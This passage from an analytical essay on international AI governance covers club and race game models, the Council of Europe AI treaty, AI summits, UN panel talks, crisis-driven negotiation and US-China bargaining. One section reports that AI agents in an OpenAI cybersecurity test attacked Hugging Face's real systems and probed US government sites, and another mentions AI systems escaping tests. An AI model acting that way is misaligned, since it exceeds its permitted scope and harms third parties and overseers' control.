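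Such a threat turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game like the stag hunt. That is a large improvement if Barrett is right that states struggle to enforce cooperation but coordinate relatively easily, as he finds in later work summarised in the lecture slides *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021).

The Montreal negotiators had other advantages. The US government estimated that cutting the gases would be worth the cost to the country even if no other country did it. Chemical companies were developing substitutes. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for it. An AI club would lack some of these advantages. A customs officer can find a banned refrigerator, but a company can send a model across a border as a file. Excluding a state from chip sales also costs chip makers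 revenue and gives that state a reason to make its own chips. The threat then weakens each year, and members may tire of paying for it.

### When states are unequal

The ten states in the example are identical, but AI development is very concentrated. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15 per cent.

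Suppose there are ten states, two of which lead in AI. If a leader restrains itself, every state gains 4 points, including the leader, but the leader also loses 6. If one of the other eight does so, every state gains 0.25 and that state loses 0.5. A deal between the two leaders leaves each of them 2 points better off, and it holds because each would stop if the other did. It also provides 8 of the 10 points of benefit that every state would get if all ten took part. This is the main argument for a two-party deal, and it is why any talks between the United States and China matter so much. But each of the eight outsiders gains 8 points without restraining itself, while each leader gains only 2, and the leaders will worry about outsiders who use the pause to catch up.

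Some rules are also useless until everyone who matters has joined. Suppose the ten identical states get 10 each if all restrain themselves and nothing if even one does not, because one reckless project could cause a disaster that affects everyone. No state gains by free riding, because a state that leaves loses its own net gain of 7.5. But each state has a veto. The last one to sign could demand payment from the other nine, who together stand to gain 67.5, and a government that doubts the danger could ruin the agreement unintentionally by refusing to join.

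Who should take part depends on the rule. A shared system for reporting AI incidents is useful even if only nine of ten states join. A ban on training a certain kind of model may be worth little if the tenth state can train it, although negotiators could safely leave out a state with no advanced chips for some years.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI* reports that all 46 members helped draft it, together with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. China did not take part.

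The hardest bargaining was over private companies and national security. According to press reports from the last months of the talks, the United States and several other governments outside the EU wanted the treaty to bind only public bodies unless a state chose to extend it to companies. The European Commission wanted companies covered, as they are under the EU's AI Act.

Under the compromise, the treaty's full obligations apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each state must "address" the risks, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. States can exempt activities that protect their national security, provided that these respect international law, and the treaty does not cover national defence.

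Only three parties had filed declarations on how they would apply the treaty to companies by late October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to companies, and Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures instead. The EU will apply the obligations through the AI Act, which it had already passed. The United States and the United Kingdom have signed but not ratified the treaty, so they haven't yet had to choose.

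The treaty had 21 signatories by then, 15 of them Council of Europe members. According to the Council of Europe, it takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three member states, have ratified it. Only the EU, which is not a member state, had done so, in May 2026. By the test Downs and colleagues propose, that ratification shows little depth, because the EU had already bound its companies by law.

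In the Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* ("Signing is easy, complying is harder", Portfolio, 2026), the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law". Governments gain a good reputation by signing, and the text is flexible enough that they need not change their laws at once. Ratification would require work by parliaments and ministries. It would also start a conference of the parties, which could not punish anyone but could interpret the treaty and gradually build expectations about what it requires. A government content with the present vagueness therefore has some reason to delay ratifying.

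Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. But few actions would clearly violate this rule when the text is this broad.

The concessions over companies and security brought in the United States, at least as a signatory. Without them, the treaty would probably have been more demanding, with a more European membership. It has one ratification so far, and would be unlikely to have fewer without the concessions, though nobody can say how many it would have.

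### Four summits

The UK invited a selected group of governments and companies to the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to discuss the dangers of the most capable models. Later hosts invited more countries and broadened the agenda.

| Summit | Governments that endorsed the text | Notable absences | What they endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None | A warning of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, and more research on it |
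| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | China, which attended the ministers' meeting | Safety, innovation and inclusion; ministers also agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China and India | The United States and the UK | Inclusive and sustainable AI, wider access, attention to jobs and energy use |
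| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | None of the leading AI powers | Wider access and development, through voluntary initiatives |

The Seoul ministers came closest to a testable rule. They wanted to identify the point at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards. Sixteen companies made pledges about such thresholds at the same summit, but governments soon turned to other matters in their own texts.

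The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration for different reasons. The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill a promising industry. The British government complained that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. Weaker wording might have satisfied the United States, but it would not have addressed Britain's complaint.

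The US did endorse the text in New Delhi a year later, though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The US could do both because the text did not commit it to anything it opposed.

This was partly a trade of content for signatures, but the summits don't show that adding members by itself dilutes a text. The number of governments hardly changed between Bletchley and Seoul, while the ministers' text became more specific. The changes before Paris included a new US administration and a host with different priorities. India, like France, cared more about spreading the benefits of AI than about catastrophic risk. Switzerland is due to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

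### Negotiating at the United Nations

In September 2024 the UN's members agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. They then spent most of a year negotiating what form these would take. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the talks as co-facilitators, who consult every delegation and write the drafts. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists consultations from January 2025, a first full draft in March, and at least five readings of it by mid-May.

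The drafts record what states gave up along the way:

- In March the panel included an expert committee of 20 people appointed by the Secretary-General, according to Hi-Network's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). In the final text it has 40 members, whom the Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints, with no more than two from any one country. Governments thus gained a vote on the names.
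- The draft of 4 June contained fewer details about both bodies, as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* points out. The co-facilitators described parts of it as "bridging proposals" for areas of divergence in a United Nations (2025) letter.
- Later in June they added an explicit limit to non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.
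- In July they dropped a plan to appoint co-facilitators for a further resolution on AI governance, as CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports. The final text has the co-chairs of the second dialogue seek "common understandings" instead.

On 17 July, the two co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), put this last draft under a silence procedure, meaning it would pass unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August.

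The panel and the dialogue that the UN General Assembly created have little power. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the panel's annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The dialogue lasts at most two days a year and ends with a summary by its co-chairs. The UN secretariat must support both within existing resources, and the Assembly may decide in its 2027–28 session whether they continue.

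Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*, described the consensus as a historic milestone, but it lasted less than six months. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay cast the other vote against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the Russian nominee, and 72 members did not vote. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

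The consensus of August 2025 therefore revealed little about what the strongest AI power wanted. A government may let a resolution pass because it agrees with it, or because it expects it to have little effect and doesn't want to be the only one to object.

### What the Geneva session produced

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva for the first dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The United States took part at working level, and its delegate spoke about adoption and economic growth.

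The panel presented its first report, but its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. They did warn that policymakers may have to act before the evidence is clear, because waiting for clear evidence could leave it too late to act.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces four areas of "emerging convergence" listed by the dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia: AI holds promise if countries weigh its risks and build real capacity; gaps in computing power, skills and infrastructure need investment; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no single government or company can govern AI alone. None of the four prohibits anything or limits what a developer may build. Civil society groups had asked for firmer measures, including prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance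 and on AI that increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

Even the agreement on human rights may be weaker than it appears. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, examines the statements that governments brought to Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not. Universal access to AI technology was the recurring theme that could produce commitments.

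### Consensus, legitimacy and information

Critics of universal forums say that consensus gives every state a veto, so the text can go no further than the most reluctant state allows. In one small example, Uruguay mentioned human rights in its own statement, but the joint statement of the Group of 77, to which it belongs, left them out.

Suppose ten governments are negotiating how long a model must be tested before release. The least willing would accept at most 1 month, the next 2 months, and so on up to 10. If all ten must agree, they can require only 1 month each, or 10 country-months in total. A club of the five most willing could agree on 6 months each, for a total of 30. The most willing government acting alone would require 10 months, the same total as under consensus. A medium-sized club does best by this measure, but it ignores free riding and counts a month of testing in a country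 with no developers as much as a month in the United States.

Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). She argued that governments and companies should protect children now without waiting for all 193, as coalitions of states have acted on climate and human rights (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

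Supporters of the UN argue that wide membership has value in itself. In IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), they say that countries with advanced AI sectors have written most of the existing rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. Governments that had no part in writing a rule plausibly have less reason to help enforce it, for instance by watching for smuggled chips. The UN process hasn't tested this yet because it has produced no rule to enforce.

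The argument that broad talks produce useful information is better supported. The consultations before Geneva drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A negotiator who wants restraint now knows what many governments would want in return. A club can also use this information without holding its own talks with 163 delegations.

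A minimal agreement can also be the start of a stronger one. The Montreal Protocol grew out of a 1985 convention on the ozone layer that required no cuts. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, recommends this approach for AI, deliberately seeking the lowest common denominator. She thinks all states share an interest in preventing an AI catastrophe, so she would leave out human rights and constitutional values and start with an alarm system, basic safety requirements and a plan for crises.

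To make parties comply, Bayer's proposed agreement would have a new organisation register the interfaces through which other software reaches powerful AI models. Those who broke the rules could lose access. Bayer concedes that companies can create such interfaces freely, so only the law would restrict them. Registration would also do little about a model that anyone can download and run privately.

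The statements in Geneva raise a more basic doubt about her plan. The interest governments found they shared was access to AI, and few of them treated catastrophe as the obvious place to start. An accident could change that, but negotiators can't rely on one. Until then, a universal agreement on catastrophe would probably have to include access to AI in return for governments' support.

### What middle powers can trade

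Most governments at these meetings have no frontier AI developer in their country, so they give up little by promising not to train dangerous models, and others gain little from that promise. They need something else to offer in negotiations.

A few countries and blocs control things that AI developers cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korean firms lead in the memory used with them. The EU can set conditions for selling to its large market. Other countries have minerals, cheap electricity or sites for data centres, but they compete to supply them. A sole supplier can ask for a share of the whole gain that its product makes possible, but competing suppliers of similar products can ask for little more than their costs unless they bargain together.

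The United States and China are both recruiting other countries. Tanner and colleagues describe Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, including the Netherlands and the EU. Taiwan endorsed its principles separately. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to found China's counterpart, the World AI Cooperation Organization. No Western country took part, and few African ones did.

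The founding documents of such groups commit their signatories to little. The Pax Silica declaration is not binding, and experts at a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise asked what the group offers, since it has no public plan. They described China's organisation as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. Neither group is a club like the one in the ten-state example, where members give something up. But they could become the basis for one, because chips and access to models are the kind of benefit that would make restraint worth accepting.

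Middle powers can also do things that a great power cannot. Costa Rica and Spain were able to write a UN text that both the United States and China let pass, and neither great power could easily have written one that the other would let pass. South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the 2027 dialogue and look for the common understandings. A respected smaller state could also host inspectors or judge disputed evidence, since it has less to gain from stealing what it sees.

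Countries can also withhold their support. The European treaty needs four more ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and any three of the 15 members that have signed could provide those three. A country can also improve its alternative to an agreement by using both American and Chinese models. Some firms already turn to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or cost too much, according to Tanner and colleagues.

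Many Pax Silica signatories most want assurance that they can keep using American frontier models. They began asking for it after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Like any other promise, this one has a commitment problem, because Washington could withdraw access in a crisis, when its partners would need it most. A partner that supplies chip-making equipment could respond by suspending deliveries or maintenance, but one that has already handed over its minerals or land for a data centre would have much less leverage.

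## Choosing when to negotiate

Governments can try to agree on AI rules now, before anyone knows what the most powerful systems will do or who will own them, or they can wait until something goes wrong. Negotiation theory offers arguments for both. One is that parties accept fair rules most easily while they cannot tell whom the rules will favour. The other is that parties make real concessions only when their present course is harming them.

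### Early, while nobody knows who will win

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan wrote in 1985 of a *veil of uncertainty*. Behind it, the parties know who they are but find it hard to predict how a rule will affect them over time. *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) distinguishes this from the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people do not know their own place in society.

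Suppose A and B are racing for a technology worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Racing costs each of them 1, and a treaty would stop the race and give each 5. If their chances of winning are even, each expects a net 4 from racing, so both sign. If A's chance rises to 80 per cent, it expects 7 and refuses an equal split, like the government with the better chips in the earlier example. A accepts an equal split only if it thinks its chance of winning is 60 per cent or less.

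*Transnational Public Goods* (2001) models the veil mathematically. It finds that self-enforcing arrangements can leave everyone better off when a shared good depends most on whoever contributes least. AI safety may be such a good if one reckless project can endanger everyone.

The veil helps only if the parties admit they are uncertain. If A and B each put their own chance of winning at 70 per cent, each expects 6 from racing, and the equal treaty fails even though neither knows who will win.

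Uncertainty can also discourage ambitious rules. States may worry that adjusting their policies to an agreement will weaken their alternatives to it, and so their bargaining power. In *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, Urpelainen (2012) finds that uncertainty about this effect hinders deep cooperation. For instance, a state that shut down data centres for a pause might not know how weak its position would be if the other side reopened the terms a year later.

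It is also not uncommon for states to take two decades or more to agree on a treaty's terms, as they did with Antarctica and the northern fur seal (Levy, Young and Zürn 1995, *The Study of International Regimes*). Talks that begin behind the veil may therefore end long after it has lifted. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, adds that governments will "wake up" to AI several times along the way, perhaps treating it first as a matter of deepfakes or copyright and later as one of national security. More senior politicians then take over, and they have little reason to trust bargains that technical officials made with other priorities in mind.

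### Late, when the present course hurts

Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, argues that good proposals achieve nothing until the parties are ready for them. A conflict is ripe for negotiation when both sides see themselves in a *mutually hurting stalemate* and also see a possible way out. In such a stalemate, neither side can escalate to victory and the deadlock is painful to both, though perhaps not equally or for the same reasons. To see a way out, each side only has to believe that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is also willing to look for one. They don't need a particular solution in mind.

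One of Zartman's examples is the civil war in El Salvador. In November 1989 the rebels launched their largest offensive and entered the capital, but they could not dislodge the government or start a popular uprising, and the army could not crush them. Alvaro de Soto, who mediated for the United Nations, later called this the point when negotiation became a serious possibility.

Ripeness doesn't guarantee talks, because someone still has to act on it. It depends on what the parties perceive, so it doesn't require an actual disaster. In South Africa both sides negotiated from 1990 because they saw a catastrophe coming. Some critics call the theory circular, because it is easy to say a conflict was ripe once talks have succeeded. Zartman replies that observers can look for signs of stalemate and expressions of pain before talks begin, but he concedes that the theory cannot predict when a ripe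 moment will come.

By this standard, the AI race did not look ripe for negotiation in early 2026. A government is not in a stalemate if it expects to win, or in much pain if it expects economic growth from AI. Both theories predict that agreement is hard to reach when one side is ahead and neither is suffering. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, A refuses equal terms and has no deadlock to escape.

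If the sides draw level, talks may become easier, but the race may become more dangerous. Zartman describes a ripe moment for negotiation as one when the stronger side slips and the weaker one rises. In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, rivals have the strongest reason to cut safety when they discover that they are nearly level.

### What past crises produced

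Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March by the London institute Chatham House. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. The United States sees no need for an international agreement when it can regulate its own companies, and China cannot accept inspections that would expose its models. A crisis would leave less time for decisions and weaken vetoes, so governments might agree to things they had refused for years. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare for a crisis, though they do not wish for one.

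Leicht reaches a similar conclusion from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Four years after the First World War, the victors were still competing to build warships at great cost. In his account, they stopped only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more naval power. He expects AI agreements to be reactive too, with political leaders hurriedly striking narrow deals after events such as a cyberattack or the spread of dangerous systems to rogue actors.

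These precedents differ a good deal in what states agreed and how much they had prepared:

| Event | What states agreed | How long it took | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval race after 1918 | Limits on large warships | Over three years from the end of the war, but under three months at the conference | Ships that rivals could count without inspectors |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and on giving help | Five months | An international agency and draft reporting rules |
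| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | A Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on bank capital | About 7 and 27 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed | A forum that the board replaced, and two earlier Basel accords |
| WannaCry cyberattack, May 2017 | Little beyond clearer norms against attacks on hospitals and other vital services | No new treaty | National cyber agencies, but no international body with authority |
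| COVID-19, from 2020 | A pandemic agreement with few firm duties | More than five years | A World Health Organization without powers of enforcement |

The naval treaty is evidence for ripeness more than for crises, since no sudden shock preceded it. But Leicht's account does not fit Zartman's theory exactly, because the Americans were not in much pain. Warships are also far easier to count than AI training runs.

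Governments moved quickly after Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and states adopted the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* on 26 September. It took effect a month later. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the agreement drew on guidelines the IAEA had already published in 1984, which the Soviet Union had helped draft. Young suggests in *The politics of international regime formation* that the agency's head, Hans Blix, also helped by promoting the post-Chernobyl conventions.

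The Chernobyl conventions require little of the states that signed them. One requires a state to report an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. Under the other, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency*, each state decides for itself whether it can help another. Neither regulates how governments build or run reactors. A duty to report might not have made any difference in April, because Soviet officials blamed the delay on their failure to grasp how serious the accident was. An AI company that reported an incident late might give the same explanation.

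The financial crisis led to much deeper rules, but they took longer. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the response's success to four conditions: every major economy suffered at once, experts understood how the panic spread, institutions already existed, and officials had emergency powers. Many poorer countries that the crisis hurt had little say in the new rules.

COVID-19 killed far more people than any other event in the table, with an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths, but governments disputed its origin, blamed each other and competed for vaccines. The size of a disaster therefore doesn't reliably predict what governments will agree afterwards. Wilkinson and colleagues offer a plausible explanation in their four conditions, but they studied only finance, WannaCry and COVID-19 in detail. Only finance produced strong international rules, and one success is not enough to tell which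 of the conditions mattered.

### When a crisis makes agreement harder

Waiting for a crisis to negotiate works only if the crisis is large enough to frighten every major power but small enough for them to recover from. The WannaCry ransomware attack infected more than 200,000 computers in a day but led to little international governance. If people permanently lost control of a very capable AI system, there might be nobody left in a position to negotiate. Reactor accidents and bank failures leave governments in place to learn from them, so they are not evidence of how often an AI crisis would do the same.

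This objection is strong against doing nothing until a crisis comes, but weaker against preparing for one. Governments don't choose whether an accident happens, and they can seek modest limits now while planning for stronger ones later. They would have a reason to put off modest limits only if a weak early agreement made a strong one harder to get, for instance by persuading the public that the problem was solved.

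A crisis can also harden rivalry. Zartman notes that pain sometimes increases resistance, because people under pressure think worse of their opponents and find new reasons to hold out. When Iran held American diplomats hostage from 1979 to 1981, the United States expected pressure to make Iran negotiate, but Iran took the pressure as more evidence that it was right to resist.

An AI crisis might both frighten governments and show them how powerful the technology is. In the earlier race game, restraint by both sides is worth 5 to each, and racing against a restrained rival is worth 10(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of catastrophe. Suppose an accident raises a government's estimate of *p* from 0.3 to 0.55. The value of racing falls from 7 to 4.5, so the government now does better by matching its rival's restraint. But if the accident also convinces the government that sole control is worth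 15 rather than 10, racing is worth 6.75, and the government still prefers to race, as the United States did after Sputnik.

Shocks can also destroy existing agreements. Young mentions a widespread belief that the United States refused to extend the fur seal treaty in the 1980s partly because seal numbers had fallen sharply. Animal rights advocates took the decline as a sign that the treaty was inadequate. After an AI accident, voters might turn against any modest rules already in place.

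### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI later described in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A series of agreements followed within eleven weeks:

- On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* with a safety pledge that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match.
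- On 25 September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.
- On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

The order of events fits the argument that crises produce agreements, but does not prove that the attack caused them. Dates can be misleading. For example, a federal investigation of AI companies became public in late September, but it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*.

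The link is clearest in OpenAI's conduct. In August the company announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, which Axios covered in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pledges of 12 September had at least one other motive, since Amodei also warned in his essay that AI was starting to speed up its own development.

The evidence is mixed for the White House accord. In mid-September, two months after the July attack, Trump was still saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He signed the accord about two weeks later, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government sites. The July attack alone evidently had not changed his mind, but an accumulation of incidents may have.

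A link between the attack and the dialogue with China is harder to establish. The dialogue came out of a summit that also dealt with tariffs, and the attack involved two American companies, so it was not the kind of shared harm that Wilkinson and colleagues think most likely to produce lasting rules. In March they had already recommended emergency channels between governments, so the idea did not originate with the attack. Drafts from before July, or the negotiators' accounts, would be better evidence than the timing alone.

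Zartman's theory suggests treating the September agreements with some caution. He warns that parties may enter talks to relieve outside pressure without intending to settle anything, and neither Washington nor Beijing had clearly concluded that it could not win.

### Terms that wait for an event

Governments can draft an agreement early and adopt it later, when they are willing. Wilkinson and colleagues point to the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to another group of gases. A US-led draft had been ready for years before governments were willing to adopt it. For AI, they recommend drafts that settle the scope, main obligations and wording in advance, include separate modules for different kinds of crisis, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement. Leicht also wants proposals "in the drawer", but narrow and simple enough for leaders to adopt in parts at a meeting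 in the middle of the night.

A draft binds nobody, and the leading state may still refuse it later. States could instead sign an agreement now that takes effect only when a specified event occurs. Suppose, as in one of the earlier cases, that A's lead has improved its alternative so much that it gains only 2 − *t* from *t* months of testing. A five-month rule would leave it 3 worse off, so it refuses. If a serious accident would raise its gain to 8 − *t*, A would then gain 3 from the same rule, so it can accept a five-month rule that starts only after such an accident. B, which gains *t* − 3, would rather start at once, but it prefers a conditional rule to none.

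Signing in advance saves time, which matters if the time available to respond shrinks, as Gan expects. The Chernobyl negotiators needed five months even though they had draft rules to work from. Signing in advance also stops A from demanding extra concessions for its signature after the accident, although A could still threaten to withdraw.

Banking rules already contain automatic triggers. Since the financial crisis, regulators have scored large banks on how much damage their failure would do, and those that score above a threshold face closer supervision and higher capital requirements. Bank regulators can demand the figures they need, but AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own accidents, and a company or state that wanted to avoid the rules could delay an investigation or dispute its findings. As with a suspected breach, the parties would need to agree beforehand on who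 judges whether the trigger has been met, and that judge would need access to company records.

They also have to choose the event that brings the rules into force. If that event is mass casualties, the rules may come too late. The trigger could instead be a capability, such as the first model passing an agreed test of hacking skill, so that the rules could take effect before anyone is hurt. But governments would not yet have suffered any harm, and the leader might be closer to winning than when it signed, so it would have a strong reason to withdraw just as the rules began.

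One possible compromise is for the rules to take effect after a near miss, such as an AI system's escape from a test, because that warning would be hard to dismiss. But OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several such incidents in 2026 alone. If any one of them were enough, the rules would take effect almost immediately, and A would again face the terms it had refused.

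## How the United States and China have bargained over AI

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to talk about AI on 14 May 2024, more than two years before their governments announced the September 2026 dialogue. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese protested against US technology restrictions, and the two delegations issued no joint statement. The two governments held no second round before President Biden left office.

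Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, made a little more progress in Peru that November. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise covered only one use of AI, which neither government wanted anyway, and it put no limit on building AI.

### From Beijing to Washington

The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said then that the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He did not think the talks would be happening if China were leading in AI. He also said that Washington would write US practices and values into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world". Negotiators do not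 usually describe terms this way when the other side still has to accept them. The White House's account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), presented it as a success for workers, farmers and industry.

On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the meeting as economic and trade talks at which the teams also discussed AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the talks before the summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

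The summit ended on 25 September without a joint text on AI. Each government published its own account:

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Channel | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
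| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The American and Chinese accounts differ only on what to call AI. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. According to Mint, an Indian newspaper, China neither confirmed nor denied this. Its foreign ministry said it attached importance to the American position, but continued to use "artificial intelligence". Neither leader therefore had to give way on the term.

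The difference is harmless as long as both names refer to the same technology. It could matter if one government later argued that "super intelligence" means only the most capable systems, because an accident with an ordinary model would then fall outside the channel. For now, neither name does much to clarify which accidents the channel covers, and the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan notes. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody had made clear what notice each side would give the other.

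In form, these are closer to parallel statements than to a treaty.

### Shenzhen and the oral understanding

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met again at a Pacific summit in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Newsroom America's summary of the text released by the Treasury, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also expected them to set up a direct channel through which either could promptly report a serious incident involving its models. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions, saying that "our interests will not always coincide".

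The first two of these are exchanges of information. If American officials explain how they test a model for hacking skill, Chinese developers don't have to run the test, and nobody has to delay releasing a model that fails it.

After Shenzhen, Bessent told the television channel CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He had not mentioned this agreement in his earlier list, and it did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

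Without a text, even the agreement's scope is uncertain. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying in one interview both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while the second would let a general approve an attack and leave every later choice to machines. The Chinese account is vaguer. According to *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, a statement that does not mention the armed forces.

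The difference matters because both militaries want to decide faster, and a person who has ten seconds to approve a strike is "involved" but can do little except agree. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to act before its opponents can. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone has defined which decisions people must make.

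It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The two leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". But Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next"), published five days after their meeting, still described the next exchange as set for November. The leaders' conversation may have been meant to count as that exchange, or officials may have held or postponed a separate session without announcing it.

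The evidence about the channel is more limited. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that two days before the leaders met, public statements did not yet explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. By late November the two governments had publicly agreed to have a channel but had not publicly shown that it worked.

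### Who thinks it is ahead

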